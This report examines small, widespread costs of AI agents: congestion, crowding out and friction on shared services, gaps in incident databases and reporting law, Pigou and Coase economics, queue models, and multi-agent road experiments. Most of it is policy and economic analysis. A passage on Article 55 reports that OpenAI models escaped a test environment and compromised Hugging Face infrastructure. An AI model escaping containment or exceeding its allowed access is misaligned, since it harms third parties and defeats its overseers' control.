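# Small, Widespread Costs of AI Agents: Detecting, Pricing and Remedying Harms That Incident Counts Miss

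## What these harms are and why incident counts miss them

AI agents are AI systems that act with some autonomy on someone's behalf, for example by browsing, calling, filing or driving. An agent that books a table or disputes a parking fine mostly affects the person who sent it, but it also uses a website, phone line, inbox or street that other people depend on, and it can leave them slightly worse off. Each loss may be a matter of seconds or cents. Across millions of requests, the total may be large or trivial, and counting incidents, the usual way to track AI harm, does not show which.

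Suppose a town office releases sixty permit appointments online every Monday at nine, and six hundred residents try to book one. Then some of them hand the job to agents, which reload the page every few seconds until they get a slot. The page used to load in one second and now takes eight. This is congestion, meaning delay or lower quality for all users when demand nears the capacity of a shared resource. The slots also run out before most people without an agent have seen the list. This is crowding out, in which some users' requests displace other users from a limited resource. The office responds by making visitors solve a puzzle to prove they are human. The puzzle adds friction, the extra time, effort or annoyance needed to do something, even for people who have never used an agent.

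The office and the residents without agents are bystanders, meaning they are harmed by agents they did not deploy or choose to deal with. Their lost minutes and the office's larger hosting bill are external costs, which an activity imposes on others and the person who chose it does not bear. If 600 residents lose twenty seconds each that Monday, they lose three hours and twenty minutes in total, but none of them loses enough to justify a phone call. This is a diffuse harm, one made of many small losses spread over many people, none of them serious alone. The agents also brought benefits, since the residents who had them got their mornings free, and somebody who works a Monday shift may have got an appointment for the first time.

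*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents and added a category missing from earlier lists of AI harms, "overburdening ecosystems". One example is a group of magazines whose editors closed their online portals because they received so many poor machine-written submissions. People may have sent those submissions by hand, and an agent would remove even that effort.

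Public data on the use of AI systems is limited, so it is hard to establish how many personal agents are at work. The nearest figures count the people who could use one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Most of that use is chat, so the figures are weak evidence of how many requests reach third parties.

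### How a harm becomes an incident

Three public databases supply most of the counts. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, has a longer definition, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, reproduce. It takes in an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

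- injury or harm to the health of people
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The third database, the AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), looks for an event that is "sudden".

People submit reports to the AI Incident Database by hand. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Mengesha and colleagues found that most of these contributors work passively: they read an article that describes an incident and submit it, and an editor decides what to do with it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gets clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform instead of volunteers, and uses language models to sort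 them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. It held 9,218 incidents at about the same date.

The sixfold gap between the two totals mostly reflects how the databases count incidents, since both draw on much the same news. The OECD monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a report on a lawsuit two weeks after the accident can enter as a second incident. Some general articles about trends also get past its filters. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened out reports without actual harm and merged duplicates across all three databases. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. The monitor supplied an even larger share of the cases on AI and children that Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected in *Safe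 by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, with 1,143 of 1,331.

Even a clean count would be hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it mixes three quantities: how much people use AI, how often a use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. One can think of the count as their product. If use triples, harm per use halves, and the chance that a harm is reported doubles, the count triples (3 × ½ × 2). A reader might conclude that AI had become more dangerous, even though each use had become safer.

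They also give an example of how little of a widespread harm gets recorded. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users who had raised the subject. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. They then combined usage data with OpenAI's published rates of bad responses and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations. That estimate could be well off because it assumes that every other chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, but it would have to be too high by a factor of about a million to match the three recorded cases. Since the gap is this large for a serious harm with heavy press coverage, it is hard even to guess at the gap for minor harms such as slow web pages and longer queues.

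### The legal line for a serious incident

Legal reporting requirements cover far fewer events than the databases collect. Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, a legal class that includes AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services, to report such incidents to national authorities. An agent that reloads a booking page would normally not be classed as high-risk.

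Draft guidance from the European Commission explains what "serious" means. For property, both the significance of what was damaged and the permanence of the damage matter, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Environmental harm means irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. The three hours of residents' time lost by ten o'clock fall far short of both tests.

The European Commission (2025), in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, invited comments on the draft guidance until 7 November 2025. No final version appears to have followed, although the law firm Latham & Watkins had expected one to apply from 2 August 2026.

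Article 73 was also due to take effect on that date. But on 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It is less clear whether the duty to report was postponed too. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems, and an online copy of the European Union's *Article 73* gives the August 2026 date. But the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and it is hard to see how it could apply before the rest of the high-risk regime applies to them.

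The draft guidance does not address the separate duty in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI has already made a report under that duty, or something like it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, recount that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office. Less dramatic behaviour falls below the threshold for a serious incident. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, places an episode involving a wiki below that threshold and adds that OpenAI has no standard of its own for reporting misbehaviour.

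California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It applies to a handful of frontier developers, and its central category of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". For small, widespread harms, the single-incident requirement matters more than the dollar amount. If ten billion agent requests each cost a stranger ten cents' worth of time, the total would be $1 billion, but it would not qualify because the requests are not a single incident and lost time is not property damage.

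Few other governments require AI incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific mandates only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, although an earlier paper, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), had also listed China.

### Where small harms drop out

These records would miss the town office's Monday mornings at four points, which should be considered separately because a remedy for one does nothing for the others.

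First, the harm did not happen on any particular day. The page was a little slow in March and a little slower in April. Li and colleagues note that both databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up without one "are unlikely to surface". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls such harms standing conditions: they continue at low severity across a large population, with no clear start date to enter on an incident form and no point at which anyone could call them resolved.

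Severity is the next obstacle. Gomez and colleagues tested which of ten incidents would have triggered a report under a set of reporting criteria. One was the wave of non-consensual sexual images that users made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, while the whole pattern scored 4 or 5. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains a working rule for adding the images up. By contrast, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance makes firms combine computer failures that share a root cause, and take into account how many clients a failure affected and how long it lasted. Article 73 of the AI Act comes close because it also covers "widespread infringements", but these require a breach of EU law, and reloading a public web page is not obviously one.

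Small costs can be left out even when an incident is recorded. When a report described more than two harms, Li and colleagues coded only the two most severe. That rule is sensible for their purpose, but it omits an hour of somebody's wasted time if the same report also describes a fraud and a defamation.

All three databases also miss these harms because they rely largely on news reports, and editors don't run stories about a page that took eight seconds to load. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of acute, dramatic and novel harms to English-speaking victims with resources, and poor coverage of harms that are slow, diffuse or far away. Li and colleagues add that sensational subjects the public already understands, especially deepfakes, are probably over-reported. Company disclosures don't fill this gap. Among 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to the securities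 filings of the firms involved, the firms had reported fewer than 2%. Disclosure under American securities law depends on what would matter to an investor, and a stranger's lost time matters to an investor only if it leads to a fine or a lawsuit.

The last difficulty is that the bystander usually can't tell that an agent was involved. A resident sees a slow page. The office may see a jump in traffic from a mix of agents, ordinary scripts and people reloading the slow page. Knowing more would require the agents' own records, but Ezell and colleagues observe that public databases, which depend on voluntary reports, usually lack material such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. Better records wouldn't fully solve this, because the page would still be slow without any one agent's requests. Gomez and colleagues found that for cumulative harms, the ordinary test of causation, whether the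 harm would have occurred without the AI, has no answer at the level of one interaction.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as its cause, record it and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the record, and the case must fit the database's definition. If half of all cases got through each filter, the losses would compound and only one in 64 would get through all six. For a slow booking page, the chance of getting through looks well below half at most of the filters.

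### What the counts do catch, and the case for thresholds

The definitions can include small harms. The OECD's wording covers a "series of events" and harm to "communities", which could easily include the town office. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also leaves governments free to decide which incidents to address. The monitor has logged at least one dispute of this type, over robotaxis disturbing residents at night in Santa Monica, California. That dispute has since gone to court, but it is logged as one entry, however many nights and residents were involved. Allmendinger and colleagues also treat an ongoing episode as one incident, together with any later lawsuits and investigations. This convention prevents double counting, but it means that a problem lasting a year counts the same as one lasting an evening.

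The databases do record harm to bystanders. In most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, the harm fell on people or organisations that had not been using the AI system, though they mention an earlier study of 639 incidents, covering AI of every kind, that found the reverse. A bystander whose face appears in a deepfake has a fair chance of being recorded, but the residents are left out because each of them lost so little.

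Small, widespread harms can reasonably be left out of a system for reporting *serious* incidents. After every report under Article 73, the provider must investigate at once, assess the risk and take corrective action, and an authority has to read the result. A harm that takes twenty seconds of a resident's time doesn't justify a week of an engineer's. A harm that is always present would also meet the criteria every day, and Gomez and colleagues concede that escalation becomes meaningless if it is triggered constantly. Their criteria worked reliably on events with a clear start, severe individual harm and an identifiable role for AI, which are the events such a system exists to find. Regulators already have plenty of those to look into. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November 2026 the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their recent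 safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU.

The argument establishes which cases deserve an investigator, but not whether anyone should measure the total harm, which can be done without investigating individual cases. Banks do this with fraud by comparing overall losses with a baseline and escalating when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues would like the same practice applied to AI.

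## How small costs add up: the economic theory

Economists usually study harms to strangers by asking what one more unit of an activity costs everyone else and adding up from there, rather than going case by case. The approach goes back to Arthur Pigou. His book *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920) describes a person A who does a paid service for B and, in doing so, harms other people who have no way to make anyone compensate them. Some of his examples involve harms as diffuse as any an AI agent causes. Factory smoke made each household in a large town spend a little more on laundry, cleaning and artificial light, and early motor cars wore out roads that everybody used.

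When a firm sells a booking agent to a resident, the agent may harm the rest of the town. Pigou saw that a better contract between buyer and seller won't fix this kind of harm, because neither of them bears it. He suggested that the state could tax activities that harm others, or subsidise those that benefit them.

Under the rule now named after Pigou, the tax on each unit should equal its marginal external cost, which is the cost that one more unit imposes on other people. Suppose a page request is worth five cents to the person whose agent sends it. The request is worth sending if it costs other people three cents, but not if it costs them eight. A sender who has to pay the external cost will make that comparison without supervision. Some harm remains, because some requests are worth more than the harm they do.

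Pigou's best-known example has two roads between the same two places. Drivers spread out until both trips are equally tiresome. But moving a few carts off the crowded road can greatly help everyone left on it while barely slowing the other road, so a well-chosen tax on the crowded road can leave drivers better off overall. Pigou meant the example to support a different, mistaken claim about industries with rising costs, and dropped it from his second edition, according to McDonald's *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013). Transport economists revived it in the 1950s, and it became the basic case for congestion charges.

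### One more request in a queue

A marginal external cost is easiest to calculate in a queue. The simplest standard model is the M/M/1 queue, in which requests arrive at random, take a random time to process, and go through a single server in order of arrival. Let *a* be the average number of requests that arrive each day and *c* the average number the server can handle each day, with *a* below *c*. Each request then spends an average of 1/(*c* − *a*) days waiting and being processed.

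Multiplying by the number of requests gives the total time that each day's requests spend in the system:

*a* × 1/(*c* − *a*) = *a*/(*c* − *a*)

To find what one more request adds, differentiate this total with respect to *a*:

*c*/(*c* − *a*)² = 1/(*c* − *a*) + *a*/(*c* − *a*)²

The term 1/(*c* − *a*) is the new request's own time. The rest, *a*/(*c* − *a*)², is delay to others, and a sender who thinks only of their own wait will ignore it. For an office that can handle 100 requests a day, the figures are:

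| Requests a day | Own time (days) | Delay to others (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

An extra request causes about 1,200 times as much delay to other requests in an office that receives 95 a day as in one that receives 20. Each request takes about a hundredth of a day to process. A quiet office can do much of that work when it would otherwise have been idle. There is hardly any idle time in a busy office, so the delay passes from each request to the next until the queue empties. At 95 requests a day, the total delay to other requests is 380 times as long as it takes to process one request.

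No single figure can therefore describe the external cost of an agent request. An agent that reloads a booking page at three in the morning may cost other people almost nothing, but at a busy hour it costs them far more than it costs its owner. Government offices may often be busy enough for each extra request to have a high external cost. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, note that many public services run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or legal duties to keep overheads low.

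*Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) uses a mathematical model of a first-come-first-served queue to show that the expected total waiting caused by one additional customer rises faster than the amount of work that customer brings. If an agent turns a one-page complaint into one that takes twice as long to process, the expected delay to others more than doubles.

To turn delay into a charge, suppose that each request is worth $2.50 to its sender, that a day's wait costs the sender $10, and that many people would like to use the office. If access is free, people keep sending requests until the expected wait costs them $2.50, which happens when the wait reaches a quarter of a day. The office then receives 96 requests a day, and nobody benefits on balance.

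If the office charges $2 per request, people send requests only until the wait costs them 50 cents, which happens at 80 a day. At that load, each request delays others by a total of 0.2 days, which costs them $2, so the charge satisfies Pigou's rule. The service now produces a net benefit of $160 a day, but all of it goes to the office as revenue. Each user still breaks even after paying 50 cents in waiting and $2 in cash. Users gain only if the office spends the money on something they want.

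The charge should equal the external cost at the load the office should have. At 96 requests a day, one more request delays others by 6 days, worth $60, but a $60 charge would deter all requests. *Minimizing the externalities variance in a LCFS-PR M/G/1 queue under various constraints* (2023), which studies another type of queue, defines each customer's toll as the expected loss that customer causes others when those others are already using the queue in the socially best way.

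Agents also weaken the only limit on requests to a free queue, which is people's dislike of waiting. If a day's wait costs an agent's owner $1 instead of $10, and there are enough such owners, requests will rise to 99.6 a day and the average wait to two and a half days. A resident without an agent would then lose $25 waiting for something worth $2.50, and would give up even though no rule excludes them.

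Agents' indifference to waiting also makes them easy to accommodate. If the office always serves people first, interrupting agents' requests when a person arrives, the agents fill idle time and delay only each other. Their owners would need a reason to accept the back of the queue, such as a lower price. *Optimal incentive-compatible priority pricing for the M/M/1 queue* (1990) derives prices that lead users with different costs of delay to choose the best combination of load and priorities.

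These numbers depend on two assumptions that can fail. The model treats arrivals as independent, which is false when hundreds of people and agents all turn up at nine o'clock on Monday. Arrivals then exceed capacity, the formulas no longer apply, and the backlog grows until the rush ends or people give up. The model also holds capacity fixed. A website that rents more servers as traffic grows may never become slow, in which case the external cost appears in its hosting bill instead. Even for airports, where delays are well documented, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare warn that estimating the delay one user causes usually takes extensive data analysis or difficult simulation, and that finding the right toll can take a long period of trial and error.

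In 1924 the economist Frank Knight argued against Pigou that a private owner of a crowded road would set an efficient toll without help from the state, because drivers will pay more for a road that isn't jammed. If Knight was right, website owners who charge agents for access could set many of the right charges themselves. But Salant and Seegert (2018), in *The Knight–Pigou Debate Revisited*, find that when two or more congested roads have separate private toll-setters, the owners choose Pigou's tolls only in a special case. Knight's argument also hardly applies to a town office that isn't trying to make money from its permits.

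### When effort stops screening

Forms, interviews and long procedures limit demand through inconvenience, as queues do. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argue that such requirements, which they call ordeals, can be useful even when they only waste the applicant's effort. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. An ordeal that reduces an applicant's wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person and leaves the first with a gain of 89. The agency learns who wants the benefit most without investigating anyone.

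Ordeals work best when they burden the intended recipients less than everyone else. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, but Medicaid, the American health programme, would cover her care only if she stayed in hospital. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser agree with the exception but defend the rule on average, because most people in great medical need would choose the hospital anyway, while people with minor complaints would not.

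An agent that fills in forms removes most of the ordeal. Suppose 100 people value a grant at 100 units, 300 value it at 10, and the form takes each of them 11 units of effort. Another 50 people also value the grant at 100, but the form takes them 120 units of effort, perhaps because they read the language badly or work two jobs. Only the first 100 people apply. If agents cut everyone's effort to 1 unit, all 450 apply. The office then has 4.5 times as many applications to read, and an application is a much weaker signal of need, because the share of applicants with a strong need falls from 100% to a third. But the grant can now reach 150 people in strong need instead of 100, and the original applicants each save 10 units of effort.

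Whether this is an improvement depends mostly on what else the office can check. If it can look up income or medical records, it loses little when the ordeal disappears, and it no longer has to turn away the 50. If effort was its only filter, it may give the grant to the wrong people, or to whoever applied first.

The main weakness of ordeals is that they exclude some of the people the benefits are meant for. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge that any feasible set of restrictions will do this. Theory doesn't settle whether a harder application favours the needy. Hanna, Alatas and colleagues (2012) point out in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* that time spent applying costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's wellbeing more. So it would be wrong to treat every extra application as a harm. Schmitz and colleagues make the same point about government services, where extra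 demand does damage only if the agency can't meet it. They cite an app for requesting municipal services in Boston that raised the number of reports by 33%, and presumably many of the extra reports were about real problems, such as potholes. They also collected cases in which officials or other credible sources attribute surges in claims and requests to AI.

While only some applicants have agents, those applicants can complete the form with little effort, but it remains as tedious as ever for everyone else. Completing it therefore becomes weaker evidence of need and stronger evidence of access to software. If the office lengthens the form, most of the extra work falls on people without agents. A fee would be harder for an agent to get around, and the office would at least receive the money, but a fee selects applicants partly by wealth.

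### Why bystanders don't bargain

Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to asking how to restrain the person who does the harm, because preventing harm to B means harming A. In the town office's case, a ban on agents would spare other residents some delay but leave the Monday shift worker without an appointment. It may also be cheaper for the office to change its own procedure, for example by drawing lots among everyone who applies by noon, which would remove any reason to reload the page.

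Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for damage, he will keep the steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he does not have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Keeping the steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size. The law decides only who pays whom, as long as it defines their rights clearly and bargaining costs nothing.

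Coase went on to stress that bargaining is costly. Somebody has to find the other parties, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that people keep to it. The 600 residents each lost twenty seconds, worth about 8 cents at $15 an hour, or $50 in total. If the agents' owners would accept $20 to have their agents reload less often, both sides could gain from a deal. But just reading the offer would take each resident about twenty seconds. Each resident would also do best to let the others pay, since the page would be faster even for those who paid nothing.

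Lawsuits fail for much the same reason. Legal liability deters harm only when somebody is likely to sue, and nobody pays a court fee, let alone a lawyer, to recover 8 cents. A resident who did sue would still have to prove whose agents slowed the page.

Coase thought that government regulation might do better where many people are affected, and used smoke as his example. He also insisted that regulation is expensive and clumsy, and that doing nothing would often be best. This is a serious argument for leaving many small harms from AI agents alone. A loss of $50 a week comes to $2,600 a year, so a town that spends $10,000 a year on a charging scheme to prevent it spends more than it saves. A scheme could be worthwhile if thousands of offices have the same problem and can share one solution.

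Agents themselves could make bargaining cheaper. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, observe that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Rothschild's published comment on their chapter, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, suggests that agents could make transactions worth less than a cent practical, because no human would have to approve each one. A resident's agent could then accept 8 cents for a slower page without the resident knowing. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) develops a similar idea for creative work, in which agents find each other, settle a licence price and control access, though it also predicts that such markets will fail in new ways.

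But the low costs that make bargaining easier also make it easier to send requests. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Each applicant has good reason to let an agent write tailored letters in bulk, but together the applicants can overwhelm an employer and make the right candidate harder to find. Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether congestion from agents' searches could erase the gains from lower search costs.

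Easier negotiation would not remove the temptation to leave restraint to others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a different external cost, which arises when firms that automate reduce demand for one another's products. Even if the firms can negotiate at no cost, they can't sustain an agreement to automate less, because each gains by breaking it. Something similar could happen among owners of booking agents. If they all agreed that their agents would reload the page once a minute, an owner whose agent reloaded every five seconds would get the appointment.

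Coase's argument also requires rights to be defined before bargaining can start. A farmer and a cattle-raiser can find out who is liable for trampled crops, but it is much less clear whether residents have a right to a fast page that an agent's owner would have to buy from them. Having the website charge agents avoids most of this difficulty, since it requires no negotiation with the residents. Shahidi and colleagues describe one such scheme, which lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages, as an application of Pigou's logic.

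### Real losses and transfers

Adding up everyone's complaints would overstate the harm. Suppose an agent books the last table at a restaurant a second before another diner can. That diner would have valued the evening at $30 more than the price of the meal, and the agent's owner values it at $25 more, so society loses $5. If the owner instead valued it at $40 more, the two together would be $10 better off, even though the diner who missed out would be just as annoyed.

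Most of the disappointed diner's $30 is a transfer, which moves a benefit from one person to another. A real loss uses up time, effort or resources and benefits nobody. Pigou made this distinction when discussing a fallacy about new technology. Canal owners wanted the railways to compensate them for lost business, but whatever the owners lost through lower prices, their customers gained. Similarly, a shop loses money when customers' agents find the same kettle cheaper elsewhere, but that loss is not an external cost in the sense that Pigou's rule requires.

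In the town office example, the slower page, the puzzle that every visitor has to solve and the extra servers are real losses. The lost appointments are mostly a transfer, because the office releases sixty with or without agents and crowding out only changes who gets them. A study that counted the full value of each lost appointment, but ignored the person who got it, could easily report a loss many times too large.

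But competing for a transfer can waste resources. Suppose an office has ten appointments this week, each worth $5 more to a resident than one next week. Twenty residents each spend $2 on computing to have an agent try to book one. Each has an even chance of success, so the expected gain is $2.50, more than the $2 spent. Together they spend $40 competing for a total benefit of $50, and the office still issues ten appointments. If everyone then buys a faster agent, they spend more and their odds stay the same.

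If a resident who needs a permit to reopen a shop loses the slot to someone planning a garden shed, the difference in what the slot is worth to each of them is a real loss, and a large one. Transfers also matter when they consistently favor the same people. Even if everyone needs the slots equally, a town may object that it is unfair for people with agents to get them every Monday, and marginal external cost doesn't measure fairness.

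## Experiments with groups of AI agents sharing a scarce resource

The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently. Suppose a hundred agents each load a booking page about once every ten seconds, at unrelated moments. The page gets around ten requests a second and rarely more than twenty. If the agents all run on the same model and react to the same signal, such as news that slots have opened, the page may instead get a hundred requests in one second and none for the next nine, which is the same average load with a far higher peak.

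It is hard to tell whether agents act in sync like this on a live website, where nobody controls how many agents visit or what they know, but researchers can set both in an experiment.

### Fifty agents and two roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used a setup related to Pigou's two-road example. Fifty agents make the same commute every day, and each picks one of two identical roads without seeing what the others pick. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on the chosen road, so it takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road. The group can do well without any agent making a sacrifice, as long as they don't all choose the same road. If each agent flipped a coin, the average trip would take 60.8 minutes.

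Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode off. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own trips over the last five days and, in most runs, a traffic message. Starting roads were random. The researchers varied only the message and did ten runs of 60 days for each version.

With no message, the average trip took 96 minutes, because nearly all the agents left the slow road each morning and crowded onto the other one. Giving them both roads' times from the day before cut the average to 71 minutes, and naming the less crowded road cut it to 64. The researchers then added a sentence to that tip, warning that many drivers would see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents used the same road, and most kept choosing it to avoid a crowd that never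 formed on the other. They were still doing so on day 100, when the extended runs ended.

This failure differs somewhat from the one Pigou described, in which a driver ignores the delay he causes other people. These agents passed up a large gain of their own. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched would need only 26.4, a saving of 69 minutes. Its move would also save the other agents 69 minutes in total, since 46 of them would arrive 1.6 minutes earlier and three would arrive 1.6 minutes later. The agents already had a good reason to leave the crowded road, so a toll might not have moved them.

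Ezaki and colleagues blame the combination of a shared message and a shared model, which leads each agent to predict that the others will move and all of them to respond in the same way. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its choice. Better evidence comes from a test with groups of 20, in which the researchers sent the warning to some agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest. Trips averaged 71 minutes when no agent got the warning, 65 when five did, 80 when fifteen did and 95 when all twenty did. Warning a few agents helped because it split up a group that otherwise tended to favour one road. A website might get a similar benefit by telling each agent to come back at a different time.

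The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted towards avoiding the recommended road, but the warning added only about three and five minutes to their trips, respectively. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini cut the average trip with the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone.

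Every prompt also told the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to try to predict one another's choices. A deployed agent might check live traffic instead. Each group ran on a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mixture of models would help.

### People on the same roads

People had much less trouble with the game than the agents did. The researchers recruited 240 participants online, paid them a bonus for shorter trips and put them in twelve groups of 20. Six randomly chosen groups got the travel times, and the other six got the tip with the warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes in both conditions, roughly what a group of 20 would average if everyone chose a road by coin flip. Some participants kept taking the recommended road, while others kept avoiding it. Under the warning, 98 of 100 GPT agents in matching groups took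 the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

Another 240 people then played in 24 mixed groups, all with the tip and the warning. They knew that some players were AI, but not how many. The table also includes the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
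| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | about 96 | about 96 |

With fifteen agents in the group, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and in the last ten days they chose it 95% of the time. They seem to have done this by sticking with whichever road had been fast, without necessarily working out what the agents were doing. Their guesses about the share of AI players averaged 63% when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

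The five bystanders did better than they would have under an even split, gaining about 83 minutes a day between them. The fifteen agents lost 303 minutes, so the group as a whole lost about 220. If owners bear their agents' delays, as they would on a real commute, most of the harm falls on people who chose to use an agent. They can complain to the company that sold it or stop using it, which a resident stuck behind somebody else's agent cannot do.

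Bystanders cannot be expected to gain in general. The five people gained because the agents left a road nearly empty, but a booking page with a single queue gives people no alternative. The game also fixed the number of trips at 20 a day, with each agent replacing one person and travelling once. A real agent may send hundreds of requests where its owner would have sent two.

The design of the mixed groups also weakens comparisons between groups with different numbers of agents. The number of agents in a group depended partly on when participants arrived, and the team approved some replacement sessions after seeing early results. These problems matter less for the gap between people and agents in the same group.

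### Seven agents and one limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that share one resource, such as a set of charging points, and have no alternative to it. The resource can serve between one and six agents at a time. In each round, an agent either tries to use it or holds back, without knowing the capacity or how many other agents there are. If there is room for everyone who tries, those agents each gain a point and the rest lose one. If too many try, the resource is overloaded and the scores are reversed.

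Johnson used six very small, old language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. They did not reason about the game. Each model received a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next number, and a separate program turned the prediction into the odds that the agent would try. Johnson then varied four things:

- whether the agents ran on the same model or on different ones
- whether an agent could learn, by adjusting how closely it followed its model's forecast or did the opposite
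- whether agents could form groups with others that behaved similarly
- the capacity of the resource

Which population did best depended on capacity. When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, identical agents that did not learn overloaded it least often, and identical agents that learned overloaded it most often. When it could serve more, diverse agents that learned almost never overloaded it. Among fifteen agents, group formation lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when the resource was scarce (a capacity of six) and raised it by about 9 points when it was plentiful (a capacity of ten).

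In Johnson's explanation of the scarce case, agents acting as a bloc make demand swing more widely. The variance of demand grows roughly with the sum of the squares of the bloc sizes. That sum is 7 for seven separate agents and 49 for a single bloc of seven. For two blocs of three and one separate agent, the most common pattern in the experiment, it is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. Identical agents that learn from the same history can end up acting as a single bloc, much like the commuters who all shared a model.

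The title overstates the result, because the "intelligence" that Johnson increased was learning, variety and grouping, rather than the ability of the models. The simple population that did best under scarcity was also not run on language models. Johnson calculated its results by assuming that each agent decides at random whether to try for a place, with a probability set to match the capacity. With two places for seven agents, each one tries with probability 2/7, and demand still exceeds capacity in about 32% of rounds. Setting that probability requires information about the capacity that the other agents lacked. The comparison is good evidence for randomising access when someone knows the capacity, but weak evidence that simpler models share better.

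Johnson also mentions a related study in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the same kind of game, and the larger, more capable models did worse. That study is more relevant to the agents people use, though all three models are now old. Johnson defends the small models as realistic for cars and medical devices that must make decisions without an internet connection. That may be true, but an agent that books permits doesn't have to work offline.

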